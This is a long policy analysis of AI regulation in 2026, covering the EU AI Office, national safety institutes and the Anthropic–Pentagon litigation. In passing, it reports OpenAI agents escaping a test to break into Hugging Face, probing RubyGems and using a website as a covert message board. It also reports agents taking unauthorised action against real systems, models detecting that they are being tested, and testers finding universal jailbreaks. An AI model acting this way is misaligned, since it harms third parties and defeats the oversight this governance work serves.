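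OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in, and even by the officials' account, that is how the Office learned of it. The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission has published a template for these reports and said that sending one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

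OpenAI did not report two other incidents, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In one, its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. In the other, in May, they targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers made the RubyGems incident public on 11 September. They claimed that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. OpenAI replied that it could not confirm this, and that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal incident report.

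OpenAI may not have broken the law. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An attempted intrusion that does little damage could easily fail to meet this definition, even if it is an important warning about the model. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty to report narrowly. A narrow reading leaves the Office dependent on volunteers and journalists to learn about incidents that might help it prevent worse ones.

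The Act may also not cover these incidents. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, so that companies and universities can experiment without satisfying rules meant for products. But a model can now do harm during such a test. The New York Times therefore called the break-in a murky area for enforcement, and lawyers dispute the Act's reach (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

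The Commission has some good arguments for its authority over the Hugging Face case:

- Article 55 requires developers to reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its release and use. That duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt.
- The exemption ends when a model goes on the market. Stan reports that two models took part in the break-in, one of them OpenAI's flagship, Sol. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, further tests of it were not tests before release.
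- The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents attacked a real company. This argument is weaker, because the Act uses the phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory and OpenAI had not planned this.

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) conclude that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that developers might not have to report future ones. That seems the most plausible reading. If the next escape involves only a model that its developer has never released, the Commission's only argument may be that a general duty to reduce risk overrides an explicit exemption, and it would have to persuade a court of that.

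The Office can avoid some of this difficulty by asking about the company's security instead of the incident. A developer that couldn't contain a model during a test may have similar weaknesses in how it protects the models it already sells, and the Act clearly covers those models. The August questions about theft, outside evaluation and monitoring fit this approach. But they can't cover a model that a company uses only internally and never intends to sell, which is one case Wills had in mind when arguing for supervisors with access to unreleased models. The Office may have no mandate over such a model, and more staff would not help.

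The Office was not the only authority to take an interest, since California sued OpenAI over the break-in in November.

### Who can check the Office

Companies have strong legal protection against the Office. Before the Commission fines a company, it must send the company its preliminary findings and give it a chance to reply. For other decisions, Article 94 applies the procedural rights in EU product law, which require the authority to state its reasons and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond.

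A company can challenge a fine in the EU courts, which have what the Act calls "unlimited jurisdiction" over it. Judges can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so this is close to an appeal on the merits. They have less power over an order to restrict or recall a model, even though a recall could cost a developer more than a fine. They can annul the order if the Commission broke the law or made a clear error in assessing the evidence, but they can't write a different one, and they usually allow the Commission some discretion on complex technical questions.

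Delay helps the Commission when a company challenges an order, because the order stays in force unless the company persuades a judge to suspend it. If the case takes two years, the company will probably have replaced the model before winning. For fines, delay helps the company, which may not have to pay until the case is over.

People who want *stricter* enforcement have much weaker tools. The European Commission describes three channels for reporting to the Office. Anyone can complain about an AI system that the Office supervises, companies that build products on somebody else's model can report the model's developer, and people who work with AI developers can report violations through a secure whistleblower tool. These reports may prompt an investigation, but the sender has no right to one. Private citizens can rarely challenge the Commission in the EU courts over a decision that is not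 addressed to them, and even more rarely over its failure to make one. The Office treats the reports as confidential, which protects whistleblowers but makes it important for the Office to publish how many reports it receives and what it does with them.

Parliament has been openly dissatisfied. Benifei urged the Office to use its powers more actively. Axel Voss, a German member from Commission president Ursula von der Leyen's party, said in a podcast that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted and that the Commission's working methods didn't suit such a fast-moving field. Other members have proposed new rules on liability for AI. Parliament can question commissioners and shares control of the EU budget with the member states' governments, but it can't dismiss the head of the Office. Its strongest sanction is to remove the entire Commission by a two-thirds majority, which is too drastic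 a response to a complaint about one unit's staffing.

None of these checks has yet changed a publicly known enforcement decision, because there have been hardly any. The August requests came after Benifei's criticism, but the Office may well have planned them already.

The Office's place inside the Commission matters more for now. It is not an independent agency, and the Commission decides on fines. The commissioners also manage trade and industrial policy, so they have other interests to weigh against enforcement. According to the New York Times report, von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided by late September whether to step up regulation, because of the possible economic and geopolitical harm if other countries did not follow. ABC News notes that EU fines on American technology companies have already annoyed President Trump.

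Pressure from foreign governments can restrain the Office, but it does not make the Office shackled in the sense used here, because a foreign government that wants lighter treatment for its companies is not part of the society that the Act protects. If the Commission dropped a well-founded case to avoid a trade dispute, companies would benefit even if none had lobbied for it. This would not be capture under Carpenter and Moss's strict definition, which requires the industry to bring the change about, but the public would be no better off than if it were.

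### National authorities

The AI Office covers only part of the Act. Authorities in the 27 member states handle most of the rest, and the European Data Protection Supervisor is responsible for AI that EU institutions use.

| Matter | Main enforcer | When the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | AI Office | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency rules and banned practices, for systems made by the developer of the underlying model or built into the largest platforms and search engines | AI Office | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
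| The same rules for most other AI systems | National authorities | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Mainly national authorities | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | Mainly national authorities | From 2 August 2028 |

High-risk systems include many that affect people's lives most directly, such as AI that helps decide who gets into a school. The rules for the first group of these systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies would need were not ready. It did so through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission had proposed in November 2025. Until the new dates, no authority can enforce these rules, so the AI Act's regulator is absent for high-risk systems. Other laws, such as those on data protection and product safety,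 still apply.

Many states were late in setting up authorities for the rules already in force. Each state had to tell the Commission by 2 August 2025 which body would serve as its single contact point, but only eight had done so by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing. This figure measures administrative readiness, not enforcement. A state that missed the deadline may have a competent authority that it hasn't reported to the Commission, and more states may have caught up since March. But a company or citizen in a state without a contact point may not know where to complain, and an authority that still lacks formal powers can't fine anyone.

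The regulators' work is growing. Chatbots now have to tell users that they are AI, and companies have to label deepfakes. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Older systems had until the same day to start marking their output as AI-generated in a form that software can detect. The Commission warns that enforcement depends on member states giving their authorities adequate resources.

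Dividing supervision between the AI Office and national authorities can also leave each without information it needs. Suppose a small French company builds a shopping agent on an American developer's model, and the agent starts deceiving customers. The French authority would supervise the agent and the AI Office would supervise the model, and each might need information from the other to tell whose rules the companies had broken. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that agents complicate this division of responsibility and may delay intervention. If the American developer had built the agent itself, the AI Office would be responsible for both. The Omnibus reduces the problem for systems that model developers build themselves, but gives the small AI Office more work.

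No single label fits all 27 member states. Some probably have capable authorities for the rules now in force. A state that has designated an authority but given it almost no staff has a paper regulator. Where no body has received the powers, the regulator is absent.

### Paper or merely new

There is a serious case that the AI Office is a paper regulator. It has some of the broadest powers over frontier AI that any government has claimed, but about 40 people to enforce them against some of the richest companies in the world. It learns of incidents mainly when companies choose to report them, and there is no publicly known case of it compelling a company to let it test a model.

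Four months may be too short a time to judge the AI Office, as the record of the Digital Services Act suggests. The Act's duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023. The Commission opened its case against X that December and issued its first fine under the Act two years later. Christoph notes that the early cases led to no fines in the first year, yet platforms that might have treated the law as a formality began to take it more seriously. On the same timetable, the AI Office would be opening its first formal case about now.

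That answers the complaint about fines better than the complaint about staff, because lawmakers settled the August 2026 date two years in advance and the Commission had time to recruit. An agency that lacks capacity is a paper regulator even on its first day. The platform timetable is also too slow for AI, since a first fine in late 2028 would probably concern a model that nobody uses any more.

The Office's small size is less damaging than it looks, because Article 92 allows it to evaluate models but does not require it to evaluate every one. Its caseload in the backlog formula is therefore only the number of models it has to examine to keep developers careful, which might be a handful a year. Forty people could manage that if enough of them were good testers and developers gave them proper access, but not while also reading 30 companies' answers, investigating several incidents and taking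 on the Omnibus duties.

"Paper" is already the wrong label for the Office's power to demand documents. The Office used that power within three weeks, on companies across three continents, and courts can review any fine that follows. Whether it uses the power well depends on what happens to companies that give inadequate answers. "Paper" is the better provisional label for its powers to evaluate models and order changes, because it has not shown that it has the people to use them. One thorough evaluation of a frontier model, finished while the model is still in use, would put that label in doubt. If the Office has not completed one by August 2027, it will be hard to attribute this to a lack of time.

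## Safety institutes that can test but not compel

The British government has a body that tests frontier models, but no British law requires developers to hand their models over. Several other governments have set up similar bodies, usually called AI safety institutes. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can demand an evaluation but may lack the staff to carry one out.

An "advisory institute" is a public body that can test AI models but cannot compel developers to do anything. It can have capacity but has no mandate, so it fits none of the four types of regulator.

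No law requires a safety institute to test every new model, so one that tests 8 of a year's 30 has not neglected a legal duty. Calling it "paper" would wrongly imply that it had.

More money would also help an institute less than it would help a paper regulator. An institute with ten times its budget would run more and better tests, but a developer could still refuse to take part. A law that required a small institute to test every frontier model without funding the tests would create a paper regulator.

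### Public bodies in twenty middle powers

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines who is responsible for general-purpose AI outside the United States and China. Its "middle powers" host no frontier developer but have some influence over how people use and regulate general-purpose models. The twenty include the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. Schwab and colleagues listed every public body given a role in 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, and recorded whether a government had created each body for AI and whether it has enforcement powers.

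| Bodies | Number | With enforcement powers |
|---|---|---|
| Created for AI | 31 | 4 |
| Older bodies that now deal with AI | 113 | About 65 |
| Total | 144 | About 69 (48%) |

More than half of the older bodies have some enforcement power, but only about one in eight of the new ones do. The four new bodies with such power are the EU AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan commissioner's office that exists only in a bill.

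Schwab and colleagues classify nine bodies as dedicated AI regulators and find that five of them, the safety institutes of the United Kingdom, Canada, Germany, India and Australia, have no enforcement powers. Calling these institutes regulators is generous, since they have nothing to enforce. Schwab and colleagues then add the institutes of Singapore, Korea, Japan, Switzerland and France, which have no enforcement powers either. Of the eleven jurisdictions with a body that evaluates models, only the EU has one that can act on what it finds.

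Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI, of which six are in binding law. Only two of those six, one in the EU and one in Korea, apply to the model's developer. Another 23 provisions set up institutes, toolkits and similar arrangements without requiring anybody to undergo a test. Setting up institutes before passing laws may be sensible, because officials who have never tested a model would probably write a poor law about testing, but a law may never follow.

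Schwab and colleagues conclude that outside the EU the gap is one "in authority rather than in capacity". Their evidence supports a gap in authority but does not rule out one in capacity, because they recorded each body's powers and did not look at its staff, budget or technical skill. Some of the ten institutes may be short of both.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has the best claim to real capacity. By the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had spent two years studying more than 30 frontier systems, including their abilities in cyberattacks, chemistry and biology. Its staff measure what a model can do and try to break its safeguards. They also run "human uplift" tests, which measure how much a model adds to what a person can do without it. Schwab and colleagues found such tests in only two of the documents they read, the EU's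 code of practice for model developers and the institute's own account of its methods.

The best indication of the UK institute's budget comes from an American comparison. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the US equivalent needs $84 million a year, which it describes as on par with peer organisations, including the UK institute. It also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year, about 57 times the US center's budget, to match the UK's spending as a share of the government's total budget.

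The institute has no statutory mandate and tests only the models that companies choose to submit. The trends report describes its testers' search for "universal jailbreaks", general ways of getting round a model's safety rules. According to the UK government, finding one took minutes with one generation of models and several hours with a later one, roughly a 40-fold improvement, but the testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. The institute works with companies on these safeguards, so it may have contributed to the improvement. But developers have their own reasons to stop jailbreaks, and the figure doesn't measure the institute's contribution separately.

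The AI Security Institute publishes a good deal for a body that depends on companies' permission. In mid-2026 it released part of its evaluation software and a five-language benchmark that tests whether AI systems identify themselves as AI when asked. It also agreed to work more closely with Germany and Australia. The trends report makes no policy recommendations, which probably helps keep companies cooperative but leaves ministers to decide what to do about the results.

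In May the institute asked in a blog post whether AI systems would become harder to oversee. One possible reason is that a model may detect signs that it is being tested, which makes its good behaviour weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. This is a problem for anyone who evaluates models, but it is worse for an advisory institute, which has little except its test results. A regulator can also demand internal documents or order a company to change its security.

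A developer that refuses a test breaks no law. The institute can wait until the model is on sale and test it as a customer, but by then the public is using it. The institute can't do this with a model that the company keeps for internal use. If the institute does test a model and the developer ignores a serious finding, the institute can warn ministers or publish the finding. Publishing puts pressure on a company that cares about its reputation, but the company may then refuse the institute access to its next model.

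Ministers have no obvious way to help. Schwab and colleagues found twelve binding UK provisions relevant to general-purpose AI, all in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026. None imposes a duty on the company that provides the model. The UK therefore has a capable institute to advise on the safety of new frontier models, but an absent regulator.

### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

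The US institute has had three names in three years. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, under an executive order of the Biden administration. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick refocused it on national security and foreign AI, and it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump had just signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which presumably explains the latest name.

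CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It exists through executive decisions and a line in the budget, so a president can easily reshape it. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, has sponsored a bill to write the center into law. The center's main tasks come from the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. IFP points out that the plan uses "should" rather than "shall" when it assigns tasks to agencies, so even the center's duty to test is not legally binding.

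Five developers have agreed to let CAISI review models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to techyes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026). CAISI needs no one's permission to test models whose weights are public. It has published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, most recently in May 2026.

#### What its budget would buy

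CAISI had about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year, by IFP's count. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the rest came from a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, half of which was for that year. The administration asked for $27 million for 2027. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in January that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). Obernolte thinks it needs close to $100 million a year.

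IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. If CAISI spent its whole budget on technical staff, it could employ 43 people and would have nothing left for computing power. In its model, IFP assumes that computing costs 8% as much as staff and overheads, or about $1 million a year at the present budget.

These figures can be used to estimate roughly whether a body without a mandate would have the capacity to do the job if the law gave it one. IFP's $84 million plan includes $13.7 million for following developments in AI and running evaluations, enough for 39 people. The table scales that headcount to each budget. It uses the same assumptions as the earlier example of an invented regulator: 30 new frontier models a year, 60 staff-weeks per evaluation, and 46 working weeks per person.

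| Annual budget | Staff for evaluations | Evaluations per year | Load |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 million (2026) | 7 | 5 | 5.6 |
| $27 million (requested for 2027) | 13 | 10 | 3.1 |
| $84 million (IFP's estimate of need) | 39 | 30 | 1.0 |

The estimated workloads depend heavily on the invented figure of 60 staff-weeks and are probably too low, because the same people would also have to follow developments in the field. Still, a legal duty to evaluate every frontier model would make CAISI a paper regulator on its present budget, and probably on the one the administration requested. The UK institute is also advisory, but it has much greater resources and might cope with such a duty.

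#### What changed in 2026

CAISI gained partners in 2026 but lost control of its work. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, became its director that spring and left after four days, reportedly because officials pushed him out. Chris Fall replaced him, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks. The order put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge of the process and of deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) lists NIST, CAISI's parent agency, among the participants. The order asks companies to share models up to 30 days before release, but does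 not oblige them to.

Moving cyber tests to agencies with classified expertise makes sense if those agencies are in good condition. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. According to IFP, CISA still lacked access to Anthropic's Mythos model weeks after its release, although the agency's job is to defend the country's critical infrastructure.

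A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the order (relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). The pause has lasted, and on 8 November an Associated Press investigation found that the center had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

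The White House has meanwhile become more involved in the center's daily work. Around April, Lutnick invited Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage CAISI. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) adds that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

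This may give CAISI's findings more influence, because AI policymakers will hear them sooner. It also makes it harder for the center to report findings that those policymakers would rather not hear. It does not give CAISI the power to compel developers, though they may find it harder to refuse a request from the White House.

### Canada and Japan

Canada has put its effort into research. Its 2026 strategy, "AI for All", promises to expand the national institute, now called the Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute. An expert interviewed by Schwab and colleagues said the institute had two branches, one for academic research and one for research directed by the government. The expert did not expect a general AI law to follow, and thought Canada's voluntary code carried little weight because the major frontier developers had not signed it. Canada does not require serious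 incidents to be reported, so the institute may not learn about the failures most worth studying.

Japan's safety institute also lacks enforcement powers, and the country has no binding law on general-purpose AI. But a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". A 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI requires tests before release and again after a major update, and suppliers that want the contract have to comply even though no law requires the tests.

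Japan's approach is effective, but a company would struggle to challenge it. The expert compared it to the security screening of telecommunications suppliers, where the government's guidance didn't name a supplier but everyone understood which one it meant. A court can review an order, but has much less to review when officials only make a suggestion. If companies always obey and nobody can contest the guidance, a body without a mandate can start to resemble a despotic regulator.

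### Whether institutes should have legal powers

Voluntary testing covers only the developers who agree to it, and a company that has neglected safety has the most reason to refuse. Even a willing developer can hand over a model only a few days before launch, leaving the institute little time to test it. An institute that depends on developers' goodwill may also soften its findings to protect its access, and outsiders would find this almost impossible to detect.

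Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want to end this dependence. Their bill would require the Energy Department to run mandatory reviews of advanced AI systems, according to Roll Call (2026). Hawley welcomed the June order but said he would go further. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI, called voluntary reviews insufficient for the cybersecurity problems that models such as Mythos raise. The bill would place the power to review outside CAISI's department, so CAISI could remain an adviser or become redundant.

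The main argument against giving the institutes legal powers is that companies would stop talking freely to them. An engineer at a developer can now tell the testers that something about a new model seems wrong. If the testers could impose a fine, the company's lawyers would want to approve the message first, and the institute might receive only what the law required. The tests could also become less useful, because an institute that expects to defend its results in court will prefer standard procedures to the open-ended probing that finds unfamiliar problems.

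Indian policymakers seem to find this argument about candour persuasive. India's guidelines for a national database of AI incidents deliberately separate reporting from punishment, and a committee on AI in finance recommended a "tolerant, good-faith approach" to encourage early disclosure. Schwab and colleagues found no other jurisdiction among the twenty that had left out penalties on purpose. The Indian examples do not yet show that companies report more as a result.

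Financial regulation offers some contrary evidence. Financial regulators in the Emirates, Korea, the United Kingdom and Israel have issued guidance on AI that creates no new legal duty. Schwab and colleagues still treat most of it as enforceable, because the regulator already supervises the firms and can raise the matter at its next meeting with them. A regulator can evidently hold legal powers and still talk regularly with the firms it supervises. But this shows only that banks comply with their supervisors, which they could do without confiding in them.

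The argument about candour is much stronger for information that outsiders may never discover, such as a model almost escaping from a test last month, because the company has to want to report it. But the institute can tell whether it has received a model without relying on anyone's candour. A narrow power to demand access for a fixed number of weeks before release would therefore solve most of the problem of refusal with fairly little loss of trust. Developers could still make access slow or awkward, so the law would have to specify what access includes.

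Another body could handle the penalties. Korea already has a version of this. Its AI law requires developers of certain very large models to assess and manage risks, while the Korean institute has no enforcement powers. The separation will reassure developers only if they know what the testers pass on to the enforcer. A reasonable rule would have testers report serious dangers but bar the enforcer from fining a company over a problem the company volunteered. Such a rule would be hard to draft, because a company could volunteer a problem just before the testers found it.

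Even a narrow power needs funding. At CAISI's present budget, its staff could evaluate about five models a year, so a right to demand 30 would be of little use.

### Who checks an institute whose tests are secret

An advisory institute needs checks even though it can't fine anyone or withdraw a model, because its findings can influence people who do have power. If CAISI privately tells the White House that one company's model is dangerous and a rival's is safe, officials may act on this in their purchases or in negotiations. Any error or favouritism in the test would then affect the decision without the public seeing it.

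The tests themselves can do damage. In July 2026 the UK institute disclosed that during its evaluations, AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people 19 times in ten runs. An institute forbidden to publish could have had the same accidents without anyone outside government learning of them.

Some secrecy has a good reason. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions that the company Scale AI developed with CAISI about chemical processes that could make either useful or harmful substances. Scale keeps the test data private because a model trained on the questions will score too well on them. It still published the main results for about 30 models. On average, the models answered half the questions correctly, and they usually answered even those they had identified as possibly dangerous.

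An institute could also publish scores while keeping the questions secret. In this case the public learned about work done with CAISI from Scale, while the center was no longer publishing. Scale sells testing and evaluation and hopes to do more of this work for the government, so its account is not a neutral substitute for a public report.

The classified cyber tests are harder to check. Under the June order, the director of the NSA decides when to share results with developers and researchers. A developer knows its model best and would normally be the first to notice a faulty test, but it may never see the result. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished its voluntary testing framework, but it released neither the document nor the measures that testers would use (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Outsiders therefore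 can't even judge whether the method is sound.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not accept important outputs of AI on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". The same standard suits the institutes. Without revealing its test questions, an institute could publish how many models it tested, which developers refused, how long before release it received each model, and how many developers changed something because of its tests. Inspectors with security clearance could repeat a sample of the classified tests.

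For now, the main checks on CAISI are journalists with sources inside the government and members of Congress who read their stories. In a letter released on 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Kratsios and Cairncross to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd argued that open findings help other researchers and that the reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models. More than four months later, CAISI was still not publishing. Congress could apply more pressure than a letter does by making part of CAISI's budget conditional on regular public reports.

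## Federal and state powers over AI in the United States

No federal body in the United States has a general mandate over frontier models. From 2023 the Biden administration required developers to report large training runs and safety test results under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial supply. President Trump revoked the order behind that requirement in January 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the security agencies now test models only with the companies' consent. Older agencies can act on AI within their own fields, as the Food and Drug Administration does with medical devices and the Federal Trade Commission does with companies that deceive customers, but none of them is responsible for deciding whether a new frontier model is safe to release.

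The federal government still has great power over the companies that make AI models, through laws on what it buys and what they may export. In 2026 the Pentagon used a purchasing law against a leading developer.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic obtained a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and won an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and analyzing foreign intelligence, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

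In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare the company a supply-chain risk, and so a danger to national security, or he might treat it as essential and invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

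Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth made the formal designation under two statutes. Pentagon offices then had 180 days to remove Claude. Anthropic told the courts it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

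### The security argument and the company's reply

The government's case can hold even if Anthropic means the military no harm. According to the D.C. Circuit in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks, and such restrictions had already stopped it from doing things that government users wanted. Nobody can predict everything a model will do, so a new version might unexpectedly refuse an order. The Pentagon can't avoid this risk by keeping an old version, since old versions soon become outdated.

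Officials also had reasons to doubt the company's intentions. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who wrote the four-page memo behind the designation, told the court that Anthropic had proposed that officials call it in real time to ask for exceptions to its limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president in January. A software maker's good intentions don't help a commander if the software stops working in the middle of an operation. Hegseth also argued on democratic grounds that the president and the voters should control the armed forces and that technology executives should have no veto.

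Anthropic replied that it could not stop Claude. Once a model is running on the military's systems, the company can't see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The two limits were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers also test each new version before they approve it. The best-documented refusals occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

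Anthropic defended the limits because it thought Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and because it thought existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI can do. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The government has the stronger argument about future versions, because a company that trains the next model has some control over it and no test can rule out every refusal. But that is true of every developer, and the government conceded in the California case that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because the company had criticised it in the press.

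Anthropic's best argument is that the Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude without labeling the company a risk. That argument is less complete for contractors, because the Pentagon could stop buying Claude and still depend on it in contractors' products.

### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic had to sue twice because each statute has its own route to court.

| | Section 3252 of the defence procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
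|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest conduct covered | To "subvert" a national security system | To "manipulate" an information technology product |
| Court | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2-1, 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech, denied it a hearing beforehand, and misapplied a law about hostile adversaries to it. She called the government's case an "empty invocation of national security" and thought its conduct was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Agencies later worked with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

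The appeals court deferred to the Pentagon in the same dispute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the definition in the 2018 act depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). A company that trains limits into its product can therefore be a risk even if its motives are good. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for advocating AI regulation.

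Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that the act covers deceptive, subversive conduct, not a supplier's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that, under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar argument, though CCIA is a technology trade group that filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also argues that Congress had other threats in mind.

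On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably take the case. Since 2018 the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases. These show that the court is willing to reverse such panels, but forecasting its decision would also require knowing how many similar petitions it turned down.

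### How far the courts restrained the Pentagon

The two rulings are less contradictory legally than they look. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute. But the two courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted, which affects whether Anthropic's free-speech claim can succeed.

In the California case, Lin checked the government by striking down its most sweeping measures, including the ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic, which no statute authorised. The government had already retreated under questioning. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the government's lawyers told the court that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and even to write software for a national security system. Hegseth's original announcement had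 not allowed either use.

The check under the 2018 act was much weaker. The act lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier only if "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Section 3252 has the same requirement, and Lin had found nothing in the record to show which alternatives the Pentagon had considered under it. But the appeals court accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" to avoid a slow inquiry into each use of Claude. It also excused the lack of advance notice because Anthropic had since had a chance to object and its objections had failed. The Pentagon itself had rejected those objections, and Miller (2026) reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* that it reaffirmed the designation in June.

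The timing also favoured the Pentagon. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the exclusion during the case, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" during an active war. The 180-day period for removing Claude ended in early September, about three weeks before the ruling, so Anthropic's customers might already have replaced it even if it had won.

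Outside briefs supporting Anthropic came from 149 former judges, retired military leaders, civil liberties groups, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google, while the docket lists one outside brief for the government. Beyond filing briefs, these groups had no obvious way to change the decision. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may now be more careful about airing disputes with the Pentagon. If so, the press and the public will hear about fewer of these disputes.

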